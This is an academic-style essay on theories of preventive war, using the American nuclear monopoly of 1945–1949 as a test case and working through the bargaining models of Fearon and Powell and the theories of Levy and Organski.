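# Theories of Preventive War and the American Nuclear Monopoly, 1945–1949

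## The nuclear monopoly and the war that did not happen

A preventive war is a war that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union, by then their main rival, to build them too. Several theories of war hold that a state in this position has a reason to fight while it is still ahead. The United States did not fight, and its nuclear monopoly has become a standard hard case for those theories.

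### Preventive and preemptive war

The reasoning behind preventive war is "better now than later". A state expects a rival to overtake it, or at least close much of the gap, and fears that the rival will then make larger demands or start a war on worse terms. It therefore attacks while the odds still favour it. Writers call the state that expects to lose ground the declining state, even if it is much the stronger, and its rival the rising state. The political scientist Jack Levy argues in *Preventive War* that the shift in power matters more than the particular quarrel between them. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is an example. Japan's leaders expected a harder fight if they waited, because Russia was enlarging its Far Eastern fleet, fortifying Port Arthur, and about to finish the Trans-Siberian railway, which would let it move troops quickly to East Asia.

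A state starts a preemptive war, unlike a preventive one, because it thinks the other side is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields on 5 June 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians disagree about whether Egypt would have attacked, but the definition depends on what Israel's leaders expected. A state that preempts would rather avoid war but wants to strike first if war is coming anyway, whereas a preventive attacker wants the war, at least in the short term, because it fears a worse one.

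People often confuse preemption with preventive war, sometimes on purpose. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), which a University of Maryland scholar wrote for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, notes that President George W. Bush described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption while his critics called it preventive war. Scholars disagree about the terms too. Alfred Vagts and Richard Tuck wrote about many of the same wars, but Vagts classified nearly all of them as preventive, while Tuck classified them as preemptive. One useful test in the study is to ask who wants to fight. When striking first brings a big military advantage, both sides may want to attack at the same moment. When the balance of forces is shifting, only one side wants war now, and the other would much rather wait.

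By that test, an American attack to stop the Soviet bomb would clearly have been preventive. Few senior American officials thought the Soviet Union would deliberately start a war in the late 1940s, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on how Soviet leaders behaved during the monopoly. They worried more about a war starting by accident or miscalculation.

### From Trinity to the Soviet test

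The United States exploded the first atomic device, in a test code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945. The yield equaled 21,000 tons of TNT, about four times what most Los Alamos scientists had predicted, according to OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan offered to surrender within days.

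Stalin saw the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed a decree setting up a Special Committee on the Atomic Bomb under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief. The Soviet project had been small until then. The historian David Holloway describes it as a crash programme from this point in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The effort to end the American monopoly was under way before Japan formally surrendered.

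The alliance that had beaten Germany broke down over the next two years. The Soviet Union installed Communist-dominated governments in Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, which the Americans saw as a violation of the Yalta agreement, and the former allies could not agree on the future of Germany. United Nations negotiations on international control of atomic energy began in 1946 and failed. In February 1947 Britain told the State Department that it could no longer afford to support Greece, whose government was fighting a Communist-led insurgency, or Turkey, which was under Soviet pressure over the Dardanelles. As the National Archives' *Truman Doctrine (1947)* recounts, President Harry Truman went to Congress on 12 March, asked for $400 million for the two countries, and declared a general policy of helping free peoples resist armed minorities and outside pressure. That June his Secretary of State,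 George Marshall, proposed American aid to rebuild the economies of Europe, and Congress funded the Marshall Plan the following spring. These were the first large steps of containment, the policy of limiting Soviet expansion and growth through alliances, aid and armament without attacking the Soviet Union.

The sharpest confrontation of the period came over Berlin, which lay inside the Soviet occupation zone. Gammon's *The Berlin Airlift* dates the blockade of the city's western sectors from 24 June 1948 to 12 May 1949. The Americans and British kept those sectors supplied by air. A month before the blockade ended, the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty with Canada and ten European countries.

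On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested an atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans had a system for detecting such tests. According to the declassified documents collected in Burr (2009), an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters on 3 September. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all caused by natural events such as earthquakes. On 9 September the director of the CIA gave Truman a cautious report whose first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia (Burr 2019). Truman told the public about the test on 23 September.

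American analysts had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon. In 1948 and 1949 they estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one, and the CIA repeated the 1953 date in a paper three days before Truman's announcement. The Soviet project was in fact twenty months behind the target its government had set in 1946. The American monopoly had lasted four years and a little over six weeks. The United States kept its nuclear superiority after the monopoly ended, since the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951.

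### The puzzle

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, which had just helped to end a war. By 1947 its government regarded the Soviet Union as a hostile power and knew that the American monopoly would not last. When Truman announced the Soviet test in 1949, he recalled that he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had declared in November 1945 that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons (Truman Library, 1949). American officials had correctly expected the monopoly to end but were wrong about when.

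This is close to the situation that theorists of preventive war describe as dangerous. Levy thinks a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack when the rising state is about to cross a military threshold, and his clearest example is the nuclear threshold. He also lists cases in which a declining state let the shift happen, as Britain did when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. Britain had little reason to fear an American attack, which explains its restraint but not Truman's toward Stalin.

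The United States issued no ultimatum either. The Office of Net Assessment study asks why the United States, having proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, did not impose it by threatening to destroy one Soviet city after another until Stalin gave way. Holloway finds that Truman made no explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union in these years. He came nearest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

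The mistaken date for the first Soviet bomb might explain some of this. An official who believed the CIA in the summer of 1949 thought that about four years remained, and a state whose stock of bombs is growing has a reason to put off a war until nearer the deadline. On this view, the United States ran out of time without noticing, rather than rejecting preventive war. But the mistake is unlikely to be the whole explanation. As the Office of Net Assessment study observes, governments have debated attacks on Iran's nuclear programme when estimates gave them a similar amount of time, so one would expect at least a serious official discussion in Washington. The United States also did not attack in the months after September 1949, when it knew about the Soviet bomb and was still far ahead.

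### What it would mean to predict a war

Much of the writing on preventive war is about how strong the motive for it is. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) proposes that the motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and its chances of victory. Other considerations can outweigh even a strong motive, so a claim of this kind implies only that wars should be more common where the motive is stronger.

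A single case can do only limited damage to a claim about probabilities. Suppose that on theory A a state in the American position has a 30% chance of starting a war, and that on theory B, where decline makes no difference, the chance is 5%. Someone who begins undecided between the two and then learns that no war occurred should now give theory A a probability of

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 0.42,

which is not much of a fall from one half. If theory A had put the chance of war at 90%, the same news would leave it at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 0.10. (The percentages are invented for the illustration.) How much the peace of 1945–49 counts against a theory therefore depends on how confidently the theorist would have forecast war beforehand.

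Bargaining models treat war as the failure of two states to reach a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They make a more precise prediction, that the declining state attacks if the coming shift in power is large enough compared with the costs of war. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), a game-theory paper that extends the standard model, the two states avoid war only if the declining state's cost of fighting is high enough. Such a model yields no forecast for 1945–49 until someone estimates the shift in power and the costs of war, and those estimates determine whether the peace confirms or refutes it.

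Nobody can look up what Truman thought a war would cost, so historians have to estimate the costs and the expected shift in power from evidence that does not depend on the outcome, above all war plans and intelligence estimates that officials wrote before August 1949. In May 1949, for example, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. It would be circular to infer from the absence of war that the costs were high and then count that as support for the model, because a model defended this way would fit any history.

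Memoirs are weaker evidence. Truman wrote in his that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, thinks Truman was projecting the ideas of the 1950s, when American strategy relied on deterrence, onto earlier years, when military planners were thinking about how to win a war.

### Possible answers

The simplest explanation would be that the conditions for a preventive war did not hold. The United States had few bombs, the Red Army could have overrun most of Western Europe, and perhaps the Soviet bomb did not threaten as great a loss as it seems to in hindsight. The Office of Net Assessment study has a good reply to part of this. It argues that the arsenal was small because the Truman administration chose not to spend more on it, and that Western armies were weak because Western governments had sent their soldiers home. If keeping the monopoly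 had mattered enough to them, they would have prepared to keep it. This does not show that a war in 1947 would have been worthwhile with the forces available then, but it does mean that military weakness alone cannot explain why there was no war.

Another possible explanation is that the United States had a better policy available. Levy notes that a state can respond to decline by building up its arms, finding allies, reviving its economy or acting covertly, and that each option weakens the case for attack. The Truman Doctrine, the Marshall Plan and the North Atlantic Treaty all look like policies of this sort. This explanation depends on whether American officials believed that containment could make up for a Soviet bomb or had adopted it for other reasons.

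The Office of Net Assessment study favours moral and political explanations for why the United States did not start a preventive war. It argues that Americans did not see themselves as a people who start wars, and that a president who wanted one would have had to make the Soviet Union appear to be the aggressor. Any scruple that held Truman back was more about starting a war than about using atomic weapons. His government had already destroyed two Japanese cities with them, and in September 1948 he approved a policy paper under which the armed forces were to plan for using them if war came.

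Finally, the theories may be wrong, or much weaker than they look. The American strategist Bernard Brodie observed that politicians seldom take an enormous risk now for a speculative gain that their successors would enjoy. Even Levy, who takes the preventive motive seriously, writes that he can think of no war for which it was a sufficient cause.

These answers are harder to separate than they seem because they depend on what counts as a cost of war. A bargaining model has one term for that cost, and the modeller decides what goes into it. If it includes only dead soldiers, ruined cities and money spent, evidence that politics prevented a war counts against the model. If it also includes the anger of American voters and Truman's own conscience, the same evidence fits the model, because "politics forbade it" becomes another way of saying "the cost was too high". The wider definition is legitimate,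 but anyone who uses it has to show, from what people wrote and did at the time, that those political and moral costs were large.

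## How a power shift can make war rational: the models of Fearon and Powell

Both sides lose something in a war, and both know this before it starts. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why two rational governments do not agree on terms close to what the war would probably produce and avoid those losses. He argued that most explanations of war give reasons why a state might gain by fighting but do not address this question. The usual argument about preventive war has the same gap. A rising state does not want a stronger rival to attack it while it is weak, so it ought to be willing to make concessions to that rival in return for peace.

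### The bargaining range

Fearon's model puts the whole quarrel on a line from 0 to 1, which one can think of as the share of a disputed territory that state A holds. A wants the number to be high and state B wants it low. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything otherwise. The war costs them c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers any share above p − c_A to a war, and B prefers to a war any division that leaves A with less than p + c_B. The settlements that both prefer to fighting, the bargaining range, are therefore the shares between

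p − c_A and p + c_B.

Because both costs are greater than zero, there is always something in between.

In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 if they agree on how to divide it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them ($50 on average, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

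The result depends on three assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. The states must be able to divide whatever they are quarrelling over. Costs in the model are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain by beating each other have high costs even if a war would do them little physical damage.

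Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states can fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war. One side may know something about its army or its willingness to fight that the other does not, and have a reason to bluff about it. Or both may see such a deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is a commitment problem. He allows a third possibility, that the issue cannot be divided, but thinks it rarely matters. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) treats indivisibility as a commitment problem too. Two states that want the same indivisible province would both do better to draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances in a war, than to fight. But they cannot commit to this, because the loser of the draw would have no reason to give up the province.

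### Fearon's condition for preventive war

To explain preventive war, Fearon lets the bargaining continue forever and lets power change. In each period the rising state, A, demands a share of the stake, and the declining state, B, either accepts the demand or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake from then on. Both states value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, called the discount factor, so a stake worth 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, or 10 if δ is 0.9. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period, then rises to p₂ and stays there.

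The way to solve such a game is to start with the later periods and work back. Once A has grown stronger, B could get (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c_B by fighting. A will demand as much as it can without making B prefer that, which works out at

x₂ = p₂ + c_B(1 − δ)

in every period. B can foresee this in the first period. The most that A can do to placate it is to demand nothing at all for the moment, so that B enjoys the whole stake once and then has to live with A's later demands. For B, the best possible peace is therefore worth

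1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c_B],

while fighting at once is worth

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B.

B attacks if the second amount is larger than the first. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms turns this into Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

The left side is the growth in A's chance of winning, slightly reduced because B feels the loss one period late. The right side is B's cost of war multiplied by a small number, 0.01 if δ is 0.9. The cost counts for so little because B loses the same amount one period later if it keeps the peace. A then presses its demands right up to the point where B would fight, and so takes from B an amount equal to the cost of the war B is avoiding.

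A two-period version of the model in *Applications*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides from 2023, makes this plainer. Future payoffs count fully, and the declining state attacks if p₂ is more than twice p₁, whatever the cost of war. A rise from 0.3 to 0.5 does not lead to war in this version, because the first period is half of the total time and one very generous offer can compensate the declining state for the shift. Such an offer is worth much less when the future is long.

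A would promise to keep its later demands low to avoid being attacked, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was strong. B cannot commit itself credibly either. If B could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept larger demands, A would gain no bargaining power from its growth, and B would have no reason to attack in the first period. But A knows that B will prefer giving way to fighting when the second period comes.

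### What the declining state is afraid of

In Fearon's model, the declining state goes to war to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. The rising state never attacks, whereas people usually explain preventive war by the fear of a later attack. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia. In Fearon's view, the war was meant to prevent Iraq from controlling enough oil to have a great deal of leverage over the United States, which depended on imports.

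Evidence that the rising state had no plan to attack does not remove the declining state's motive for preventive war, because the declining state could still lose a great deal in negotiations. It can fear that loss without thinking badly of the other government. In the model, each side understands the other's aims perfectly and knows that the other would rather avoid a war. A stronger state will ask for more because it can get more, whatever its leader or ideology.

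The war also does not depend on a disagreement about which side is stronger, which a common theory treats as the cause of war. The two states agree about their present chances and about how those chances will change, and they fight partly because they agree. Powell thinks this is the more important lesson. In models where private information causes war, fully informed states would always settle, so learning more about each other should bring states closer to a settlement. He points to Britain in the 1930s, where the opposite happened. British leaders made repeated concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. They became more willing to fight after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, when they were surer what he wanted and saw no way to accommodate it.

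The two causes can also work together. Levy cites Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 as a preventive war, and Fearon uses it as an example of private information. Japan's chief of staff estimated that Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and so saw no need to compromise. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but could not have shared it without revealing how it planned to fight.

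Fearon reads 1914 in a similar way. German leaders feared what Russia would do with its growing army, above all in the Balkans, where a bolder Russian policy might have broken up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have offered to hold back there, but the offer would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia, but he thinks it made them much more willing to risk war.

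### Powell's more general condition

Powell looked for a single condition that would explain preventive war and several other kinds of destructive conflict, including coups and civil wars. In all of them, two sides are dividing a flow of benefits, neither can make binding promises about the future, and either can use force to secure a share, though doing so destroys some of the total.

Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2, and let the flow be worth 1 per period, or B = 1/(1 − δ) in total. (This B is an amount and has nothing to do with Fearon's state B.) Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each state could secure for itself by fighting at time t. To keep the peace now, state 1 has to offer state 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of the present period, which is worth 1. It can also promise something for the future, but state 2 will not believe a promise that leaves state 1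 with less than state 1 could then win by fighting. The most it can credibly promise for later is therefore B − M₁(t+1), and the declining state fights if

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

Since B = 1 + δB, the same condition can be written as

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much the rising state's strength grows in one period. The right side is what both states together save by not fighting. When power shifts by more than this saving, the rising state cannot credibly offer enough to keep the declining state from attacking.

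For preventive war Powell assumes that fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake for good. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from p to p + Δ, the condition becomes

[δ(p + Δ) − p](1 − d) > d,

and for very patient states, whose δ is close to 1, it shrinks to

Δ(1 − d) > d.

A patient state facing a shift of 0.2 would go to war if war destroyed less than a sixth of what was at stake.

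In these models, the same inequality also describes preemption, which is usually defined separately from preventive war, though a state may have both motives at once. Suppose a state's chance of winning is higher by f if it strikes first and lower by f if its rival does. Talking gives the rival the chance to strike first, which would lower the state's chance of winning by 2f. Patient states fight if 2f(1 − d) > d, which is Powell's condition with 2f in place of Δ.

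### One power shift, two answers

The two conditions can give very different forecasts for the same shift in power, even though they look alike. Suppose δ = 0.9, so the whole stake is worth 10, and the rising state's chance of winning increases from 0.3 to 0.5 in one period.

Fearon's formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15 on the left and 0.01 × c_B on the right, so war would follow unless it cost the declining state more than 15, which is more than the entire stake. The formula fails before that point because it allows the rising state to demand 0.5 + 0.1 × c_B of the stake. That share exceeds 1, which is impossible, when c_B is above 5. Above that cost, the declining state expects nothing after the shift, and the best peace it can get is worth the 1 it receives in the first period. Fighting at once is worth 7 − c_B. So war follows unless it costs the declining state more than 6, which is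 most of the 7 it could expect to win by fighting.

Under Powell's formula, war follows only if 0.15 × (1 − d) is greater than d, the share of the stake that war destroys. This holds when d is less than about 13%.

The two models measure the cost of war differently. Fearon's c_B is a one-off loss to the declining state alone, while Powell's d is a share of the total, destroyed for good. Powell prefers d because a one-off cost becomes trivial beside the total when states are very patient. But this difference explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it arises because the rising state makes the demands in Fearon's game, while the declining state makes the offers in Powell's version of it.

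Suppose that a war would destroy 30% of the stake. Fighting at once is worth 70% of 7, or 4.9, to the declining state. After the shift, either state could get 3.5 by fighting, and keeping the peace would save 3. If the declining state makes the offers, it gives its rival 3.5 and keeps the other 6.5. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.85 to it, and it does not attack. If the rising state makes the offers, the declining state gets only 3.5, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 to it, and it attacks. The shift in power and the destruction are the same in both cases, so whether the declining state attacks depends on which state gets the 3 that peace saves.

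If the rising state makes the offers in Powell's version, war occurs whenever it would destroy less than 60% of the stake, compared with 13% before. If the two states split the savings from avoiding war evenly, the threshold is about 21%. Conversely, if the declining state makes the offers in Fearon's version and both states have equal costs of war, the highest cost at which it will fight falls from 6 to about 0.8.

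Powell states that his general condition is sufficient for war, meaning that no arrangement can keep the peace where it holds, but not necessary. If the condition fails, as it does in this example when a war destroys 30% of the stake, the outcome depends on who has more bargaining power. Anyone who applies these models to a real case therefore also has to judge who would set the terms after the shift.

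### The speed of the shift

The same rise from 0.3 to 0.5 looks much less dangerous if it takes four periods, with the chance of winning going up by 0.05 each time. For the first step, Powell's formula gives 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.015, so a war would have to destroy less than 1.5% of the stake to be worth fighting. The later steps give even smaller numbers. A war that destroyed 10% of the stake would be worth fighting if the shift came all at once, but not at any of the four steps.

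But a test that looks at one period at a time can miss the danger in a long decline. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. In the example, the declining state should compare fighting at once with the best peace it could have, which is to hold the entire stake for four periods and then share it on worse terms. With δ = 0.9, this raises the threshold from 1.5% to about 2.7%, which is still very low. The table gives the highest share of the stake that a war can destroy and still be worth starting for the declining state.

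| Who makes the offers | Shift in one period | Same shift over four periods |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state | 13% | 3% |
| Rising state | 60% | 13% |

A slower shift hardly helps if the declining state is more patient. With δ at 0.99 and the declining state making the offers, the threshold is about 16% for a sudden shift and 15% for one that takes four periods. In the first version, peace held because the declining state could keep everything for four periods, which was worth 3.4 out of a total of 10. For the more patient state, those periods are worth about 4 out of 100. So a slow shift helps keep the peace only if it is slow compared with how far ahead the declining state looks.

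### Giving up power to avoid a war

The rising state also loses from the war. Fearon notes that although its promises are not credible, it can prevent the war by giving up some of the sources of its future strength. In the example with the sudden shift, suppose that the declining state makes the offers and a war would destroy 10% of the stake. War follows, and the rising state's expected payoff is 2.7. If the rising state limits its growth so that its later chance of winning is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the declining state no longer wants to attack, and the rising state's share of the peace is worth about 3.6.

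Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain something too, to give them less reason to attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved the point formally with a model in which two states divide both a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. War never happens in equilibrium, however large or fast the coming shift would have been. Handing over cannons actually weakens a state, so its rival doesn't have to rely on a promise about future behaviour, which would be hard to believe. His examples of states bargaining over power itself range from demilitarized zones to the European Coal and Steel Community. In the Cuban missile crisis, the two sides negotiated over the missiles themselves, which would have strengthened the Soviet position once they were ready to fire.

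If such transfers always worked, there would be no preventive wars, but Chadefaux identifies several obstacles. Other countries may be involved, domestic politics may deter a government from making the transfer, and some kinds of strength are hard to hand over. His theorem also assumes that the resources matter only for fighting. If they are valuable in themselves, as land is, and one state cares more about the future than the other, the bargain can fail.

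Some sources of power also cannot be divided. A state can give away flat farmland a mile at a time, but it must give up the mountain pass that protects the rest all at once. Powell finds that when the state making the concession also sets the terms, war follows if conceding an indivisible source of power would shift the chance of victory by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 10% of the stake, the threshold is about 11 percentage points. An atomic weapon seems more like the mountain pass than the farmland, since the first bomb matters most. This indivisibility was one of the difficulties facing the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

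In both Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, the shift in power simply happens, like population growth. But a state has to decide to build a bomb, and later models in which arming is a choice lead to different conclusions.

### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell also describes how war can occur without a shift in power. In the models so far, keeping an army costs nothing. Suppose instead that two states must divide their resources between consumption and arms in every period, indefinitely, and that each must spend enough on arms to deter the other from attacking. A state that fought and won would no longer need arms, so it could spend all its own resources and the loser's on consumption.

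Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of their combined resources that the two states spend on arms each period. For patient states, at least one of them prefers war if

d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d)g.

Here d is again the share that a war destroys. The term g is the advantage an attacker gains from being able to arm for the war in advance. It equals the difference between state 1's chance of winning when it attacks and its chance when state 2 attacks. Without this advantage, two states that spend 15% of their resources on deterring each other are in danger of war if it would destroy less than 15%. An attacker's advantage raises this threshold. If the states spend 10% on arms and g = 0.1, a war is worth starting for at least one of them if it destroys less than about 18%.

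Both states would be better off if they disarmed together, but neither could trust the other to stay disarmed, so this too is a commitment problem. Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *Causes of War* (2005) list the costs of peace as a separate cause of war, alongside private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

Powell's evidence that leaders think this way is a letter that President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, in 1953, four years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried about having to do it indefinitely. The expense, he wrote, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He added that the government would then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best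 moment it could choose. The motive for war in Fearon's model weakens once the power shift is over and the declining state has little more to lose by waiting, but the expense of deterrence continues every year.

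## Levy, Organski and Copeland on decline and war

Bargaining models represent a shift in power as a single number, the change in one state's chance of winning a war. Governments have to guess at that number from railways, army budgets and factory output, and they do not all fear the same thing. Levy notes that German leaders in 1914 worried most about the army Russia would have by 1917, while Japan's leaders in 1941 worried more about their shortage of raw materials and an American economy they could not keep up with. Levy, A. F. K. Organski and Dale Copeland, political scientists who wrote about such fears mostly without mathematics, disagree about which side starts the war and when.

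### Levy's preventive motivation

In his 1987 article, Levy argues that the preventive motive depends on what leaders expect. An imagined decline can give them a strong reason to fight, but a real decline gives them none if they don't notice it. The German historian Fritz Fischer called a war preventive only if the target really meant to attack within a few years, which made it easier for him to argue that Germany's war in 1914 was unprovoked aggression. Levy rejects this narrower definition because a state's motive depends on its own beliefs, not on its rival's actual plans.

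Levy's first conditions are the speed and depth of the expected decline, and he later added whether it will last. In the mid-1930s the British government thought Germany's growing lead in arms would be temporary, and Levy considers this belief the critical reason for appeasement. Speed matters partly because leaders who do not know how far a rival will rise judge by how fast it is rising. A fast rise also leaves them less time to rearm or find allies.

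Leaders also consider how likely a later war is. In 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, said that he thought war unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Levy remarks that statesmen who call a war inevitable presumably mean that it is very probable. When they think a later war is less likely, he expects them to prefer a limited strike, which carries fewer risks than a full war. The likelihood of a later war plays no part in Fearon's model, where the rising state never attacks. Levy's more recent definition of preventive war covers both the risk of a worse war and the loss of bargaining leverage.

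The last of the main conditions is a good chance of winning now with acceptable losses. Levy thinks the preventive motive grows with that chance only up to a point, because a state with an enormous lead over a weak but growing rival faces no immediate threat and has less reason to hurry. The motive should be strongest when the state still expects to win but can see its rival catching up. A threshold such as acquiring nuclear weapons is an exception, because crossing it can matter even when the rival is still far weaker. An American official in 1946 could have seen the same lead as a reason to attack or a reason to wait, depending on how much he thought one Soviet bomb would change.

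Attitudes to risk complicate these calculations. Levy draws on experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people who faced a certain loss often chose a gamble that was worse on average. Someone who is sure to lose $100 might prefer an even chance of losing $250 or nothing, although the average loss is $125. Leaders who regard their state's present position as normal and expect to lose it are in a similar situation, so they might choose war even if, on average, it would leave the state worse off than peace. This partly answers Brodie's remark that politicians seldom take huge risks for a speculative gain, since leaders of a declining state may see war as a way to avoid a loss. However, people choosing between small sums in a laboratory may not be a good guide to how cabinets decide on war.

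Levy also disputes the Office of Net Assessment study's test for distinguishing preemption from prevention, which holds that both sides may want to strike first in preemption but only one side wants war in prevention. In 1973 Israel had an incentive to let its enemies strike first because it was the stronger side and could withstand the attack. Two states can also fear decline at the same time if one misjudges the trend or if they measure power differently. France feared a rising Prussia in 1870 while Prussians worried about French army reforms. In 1941 Japan may have been protecting its superiority in East Asia while the United States was protecting its global position.

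A state with a preventive motive may even want its rival to fire the first shot. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, insisted that Russia must mobilise first because he was concerned about opinion in Britain and believed the German Social Democrats would vote money only for a defensive war. Historians therefore need evidence of what leaders wanted, since knowing who attacked is not enough to identify a preventive war. A government may also claim a preventive motive to excuse aggression.

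Levy's working hypothesis in 1987 was that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for their long-term security, because alliances are short-lived and don't remove the source of a threat, as an attack sometimes can. In his later essay he gives more weight to allies and rearmament as alternatives to war. He argues that Israel's motive for attacking Egypt in 1956 was stronger because Israel had failed to get arms from France or the United States after the large Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955. The North Atlantic Treaty looks like only a partial counterexample to the 1987 hypothesis, since in 1949 the European members relied on American power much more than the United States relied on theirs.

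### Power transition theory and the dissatisfied challenger

Organski introduced power transition theory in 1958. He described the world's states as a hierarchy led by one dominant nation. That nation largely shapes the rules of trade and diplomacy, and it and its friends benefit from them. A country that industrialises later may find that the rules were made without it and give it less than its new strength could win. According to Greve and Levy, the theory's central claim is that a major war is most likely when a rising and dissatisfied challenger approaches parity with the leading state. A satisfied challenger can overtake the leader peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain.

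This contradicts the older balance-of-power theory, in which rough equality keeps the peace because neither side can be confident of winning. Organski argued that a large lead keeps the peace, because the dominant state has no need to fight and the others would lose if they tried. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980) and traced the great wars to the different growth rates of the two most powerful nations. In their data on the major powers since the later nineteenth century, the strongest states went to war with one another only when one was overtaking the other, but about half of the overtakings did not lead to war.

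One objection to theories that make the challenger the attacker is that a state growing stronger every year has an obvious reason to wait. Levy adds that in experiments on risk, people with a nearly certain gain ahead of them tend to avoid gambles. Organski answered that a rapid rise makes a challenger more inclined to fight, because its leaders are new to great power and the established states have had no time to make room for them. He originally expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but by 1980 he and Kugler placed the attack after the overtaking, when the challenger has less to gain by waiting.

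A small calculation shows when waiting stops being worthwhile. Use the payoffs from the earlier examples, with a stake worth 1 per period and a discount factor δ of 0.9, so that the whole is worth 10. The challenger now holds a share s of the stake, has a chance p of winning a war today and a chance p + Δ next period, and would pay a one-off cost c for fighting. It does better to wait a period and then fight than to fight at once if

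s + δΔ/(1 − δ) + (1 − δ)c > p.

Suppose that the challenger has reached parity, so p is 0.5, but holds only 0.2 of the stake, and that c is 1. Fighting today is worth 4. If its chance of winning will be 0.55 next period, waiting is worth 4.25 and it waits. If the chance will be only 0.52, waiting is worth 3.98 and it attacks. A challenger that already held half the stake would not fight at all, since peace on those terms is worth 5.

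So a dissatisfied state may well start a war, but it is most likely to do so when its growth is running out. Kim and Morrow reached a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which a rising state is more willing to fight if it is dissatisfied, tolerates risk, expects to lose little in a war and is growing slowly. The last condition is a problem for Organski, whose reply to the objection relied on a rapid rise. Kim and Morrow also see nothing special about parity, since a predictable rise to 70% of the leader's strength should have the same effect on a state's demands as a rise to 100% or 130%. They doubt that grievances would pile up until only a great war could settle them, because a state can press for concessions as it gains strength. They explain the great wars as small ones that spread when other powers joined in, often to the surprise of the states that began them.

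The dominant state's behaviour also needs explaining. If a challenger will overturn the existing order once it is strong enough, the leader should want to crush it long before then. According to Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, Kim and Morrow raised this question, as did DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, who pointed out that the rise itself threatens the order the leader wants to keep. Duan, in *Power transition in process*, answers that a leader finds it hard to tell who the challenger will be, especially if the rising state is careful to be accommodating. That may explain a good deal about other periods, but it does not explain American inaction after 1947, when Truman's government had no doubt who its rival was.

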